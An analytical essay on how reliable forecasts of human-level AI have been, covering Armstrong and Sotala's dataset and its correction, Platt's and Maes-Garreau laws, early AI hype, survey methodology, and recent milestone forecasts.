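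Armstrong and Sotala had expected forecasts of human-level AI to be poor, because experts do best when they soon find out whether they were right, and people who make these forecasts get no such feedback. They also distinguished "grind", progress through a known kind of hard work, from insight. Project managers can often estimate how long grind will take. Insight is harder to predict, which is why mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. A forecast based on a hardware date treats AI as pure grind. They thought this was legitimate only if the forecaster had shown that AI needs no new insights, and they found that forecasters often skipped that step.

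### The column that did not mean "expert"

The study's best-known finding was that experts and non-experts gave similar dates. Thirty-four per cent of the experts' forecasts and 39 per cent of everyone else's fell in the 16-to-25-year range. Armstrong and Sotala repeated the finding in a 2014 paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of expert and non-expert predictions came from a misread spreadsheet. The spreadsheet had no column for expertise, but it did record how each person had reached the prediction. One possible entry was "expert authority", which roughly meant that the prediction was based on an expert's intuition. Armstrong and Sotala had counted the 62 predictions with that entry as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'. Kurzweil and Moravec were in both groups because they gave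 reasons for some predictions and not for others.

Sotala (2016), in his own *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding about what the data meant. He added that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data. Armstrong then compared four groups:

| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
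|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

He warned that the data were very sparse, but the groups do look different. AGI researchers may expect AI sooner because they know more about it, or people who already expect it soon may be more likely to work on it. Only the second explanation is a reason to add years to their dates, and it's impossible to tell from the table which one is right.

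AI Impacts measured one correctable bias by comparing the public forecasts with seven surveys of similar people. The survey's median was later by 7, 11 and 23 years in three comparisons, and the dates roughly matched in the other four. AI Impacts put the overall difference at about a decade, and suspected that people with surprising views are keener to publicise them. Someone who has read only public forecasts might therefore add up to ten years to estimate what the typical researcher thinks, though that opinion may itself be wrong.

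### Always thirty years away

In his 1993 essay, Vinge acknowledged that the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same claim for thirty years. This observation has since become known as "Platt's law", which holds that forecasters always put AI about thirty years in the future. People have used the law against Cotra's 2020 report, whose median forecast was about thirty years away. Some readers thought the law was an important part of Yudkowsky's case against her report, but others thought those readers had misread him.

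The law describes the middle of the collection well. In the cleaned data, the median forecast was for 30 years ahead, and forecasts from before and after 2000 had similar ranges. But most were made within twenty years of one another, so they are weak evidence about whether the pattern lasts. All six forecasts made before 1980 were for less than 30 years ahead, which would happen by chance only about once in 64 times.

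The table of groups shows that "always" is too strong. Armstrong tested a version of the law with a range of 20 to 30 years and found that 15 to 25 years fitted better. The most common answer is earlier than the median because a minority of forecasters gave very distant dates.

Even if forecasts always put human-level AI thirty years away, they would not have to be biased. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI needs one more breakthrough, which has a 1-in-44 chance of happening each year. Her median date will stay about thirty years away until somebody makes the breakthrough. If she has the odds right, adding years to her date would make her forecast less accurate.

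### Just within a lifetime

According to the Maes-Garreau law, people predict that an exciting technology will arrive around the last date they could still be alive to enjoy it. Kevin Kelly, a *Wired* editor, proposed the law in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. She compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy, and the two matched. According to Kelly, nobody kept the data.

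Armstrong and Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law on 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. About 18 per cent would have done so if the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after that death.

In *The Maes-Garreau Law*, AI Impacts compared predictors' ages with how many years away they expected AI to be. If everyone expected AI at the age of eighty, a 30-year-old would put it 50 years away and a 70-year-old only 10, so age and predicted years until AI would have a correlation of −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is close to zero. AI Impacts concluded that the law probably fails for human-level AI. It may still hold for mind copying, which would save the predictor from death more directly. Many people do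 expect AI within their lifetimes, but a young person who predicts it in twenty years would be among them whether or not she hopes it will save her from death.

### How optimistic was the early field?

People who argue for adding years to any AI forecast usually cite the famous early predictions. Muehlhauser (2016) studied past forecasts in their original sources and concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that it was real but people often exaggerate it.

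Some of the predictions were as bold as they are reputed to be. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1994, give or take ten years.

Other forecasts look different in context. Simon's most quoted line, from 1960, is that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as rough manual work and face-to-face service. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article made at least one factual error, calling Alan Turing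 "Ronald". In 1977, Minsky's colleague John McCarthy gave a range of five to 500 years for human-level AI.

The best evidence about ordinary researchers is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. In it, 27 per cent expected computers to show adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50. A majority were too early, but a large minority had not been proved wrong by 2022. Armstrong and Sotala's collection seems to count all 67 responses as a single prediction, with the same weight as a magazine quote from one enthusiast.

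Muehlhauser also found that the enthusiasm did not last. The collection contains only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all based on hardware dates. The commercial boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area, and few people connected it with human-level AI.

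The collection is also narrow because 46 of the 65 forecasts in the cleaned version came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who knew one another from 1990s mailing lists, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most early AI papers gave no date, and Muehlhauser thought sceptics may have had less reason to publish one.

It would have been hard to know at the time whose forecasts needed correcting. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that existing methods would not produce human-level AI, and Muehlhauser judged him largely right, for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues agreed that Dreyfus did better than the scientists who launched the field at Dartmouth College in 1956, but thought the scientists should have been more reliable by any reasonable measure.

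### What a survey's median year means

A survey reaches people who would never have published a date, but its headline year is easy to misread. Müller and Bostrom's survey asked respondents for the year by which they thought human-level AI had a 50 per cent chance of existing. The median answer was 2040, which means only that half the respondents gave that year or an earlier one. They also assumed that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

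AI Impacts, which has run the largest series of these surveys, combines answers differently in its published papers. It fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent. Suppose three people give AI a 90, 45 and 45 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2040. The average is 60 per cent, so the combined forecast reaches 50 per cent before then. Two of the three people don't reach 50 per cent until after 2040, so the median of their 50 per cent dates is also after 2040.

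Respondents to the series estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The fourth edition dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the results of all four editions in its article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Year of survey | Year with a 50 per cent chance | Years ahead |
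|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The researchers' date moved nineteen years earlier between the first survey and the last, which contradicts Platt's law. If they had always put AI thirty years away, the date would have moved later, from 2046 to 2054. New wording is unlikely to explain the change, at least up to 2023, because the questions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) were nearly identical to those in the two earlier editions.

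However, wording has a large effect within each survey. Respondents give a much later date for AI doing every occupation than for AI doing every task. The date for occupations moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2098 in the 2024 survey, but that was still 56 years after the date for tasks, and AI Impacts could not say why the gap is so large. A contributor to the forum discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* suspected that respondents had not thought about it very carefully. Respondents might also have had in mind jobs that customers would still want a person to do.

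Survey results also depend on who answers. In 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got replies from 10 per cent and used 1,580 of them. It thought that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it drew its list. Sarma and colleagues worry that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Having too few company researchers might make the dates too late, and having too many optimists might make them too early, but nobody has measured either bias well enough to correct for it.

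The Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel some questions about what the panel itself will believe later, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. In one, the average expert expected 23 per cent of panelists to say in 2030 that AI had followed something like a "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, but changed the wording after critics objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The two claims differ because someone could be sure that 23 per cent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and equally sure that the majority will choose another.

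The institute's 2026 question on AGI also depends on the panel's later judgement. In the spring, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, said 2047. These dates are later than those of the AI Impacts survey, but they are for a different event. The panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical.

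### Milestones against outcomes

Nobody can yet check those dates against an agreed arrival of human-level AI, but some forecasters have estimated the odds of narrower achievements that have since happened. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal score.

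A single miss proves little, because an event that a good forecaster gives a 2.3 per cent chance will sometimes happen. The contributor to *The case for AGI by 2030* recalled, however, that the same sort of forecasters had also been very wrong about computing power, and pointed out that they had earned their reputation on short-range political questions. In 2026 the institute itself said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

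Other recent forecasts were also too early. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, a forum post, cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as predicting in 2016 that AI would take over all radiology jobs by 2021. Hinton's actual claim was milder: deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and people should stop training new ones. Neither version had come true by 2021. The post also cites the many executives and engineers who promised that fully self-driving cars would be widespread long before now.

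The table adds ten years to several of these predictions, as a standard correction might.

| Forecast | What happened | Error | With ten years added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: computer chess champion by 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early | 20 years too early |
| A reader of Armstrong's 2012 post: computers master Go by about 2030 | 2016 | 14 years too late | 24 years too late |
| Hinton, 2016: AI better than radiologists by 2021 | Not by 2021 | Too early | Closer |
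| Kokotajlo, 2021: AI beats people at Diplomacy in 2025 | 2022 | 3 years too late | 13 years too late |
| Superforecasters, 2022: Olympiad gold by 2025 very unlikely | 2025 | Too late | Further off |

The exact error is known for three of the forecasts, which were on average about four years too early. Simon's forecast was much too early and the other two were too late, so adding four years to each would improve Simon's slightly and make the other two worse. An average error is a useful correction only if the individual errors are reasonably alike.

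The table may show a pattern. The forecasts whose dates were too late were about games and mathematics, where a program gets a clear score, while Hinton's was about a whole job. Chess doesn't fit this pattern, and five cases chosen because they are well known can't establish a rule. But past forecasts about the same kind of task would be a better basis for correcting a forecast than one number for all of AI.

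### Why errors about arrival are different

According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the founders of AI believed that a program that grasped the essence of great chess would also have grasped the core of human thought. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but it could only play chess. So a forecaster who predicts AI's success at a mathematics contest ten years too late may still predict human-level AI too early, if the work that remains after such milestones turns out to be the hard part.

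Revisions to a forecast don't measure its error either. Between 2021 and 2023, the Metaculus date for general AI moved sixteen years earlier, to 2033. Subtracting another sixteen years to correct for bias would have given 2017, which had already passed. The date fluctuated in 2025, but in July 2026 it was October 2032, almost the same as three years before.

Until human-level AI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be proven wrong. Suppose a hundred people each name a different year from 1981 to 2080, and it arrives in 2030. By the end of 2026, 46 of them have been wrong, all because they named a year that was too early, which makes the group look far too optimistic. After 2030, the count is 49 too early and 50 too late, so the group was not biased, even though its record would have suggested a bias for almost fifty years.

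A bigger survey doesn't solve this. All 1,580 researchers in the latest one were predicting the same event, so there will be only one outcome to compare with their answers. Many of them will also have read the same papers and made the same mistakes.

People may also disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the technology site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. On that definition, 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed, while 52.4 per cent thought it still needed a fundamental breakthrough.

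If the 22.3 per cent are right and human-level AI arrived in 2026, most of the computer scientists who answered in 1972 predicted it too early, and the median expert in Müller and Bostrom's survey forty years later predicted it fourteen years too late.
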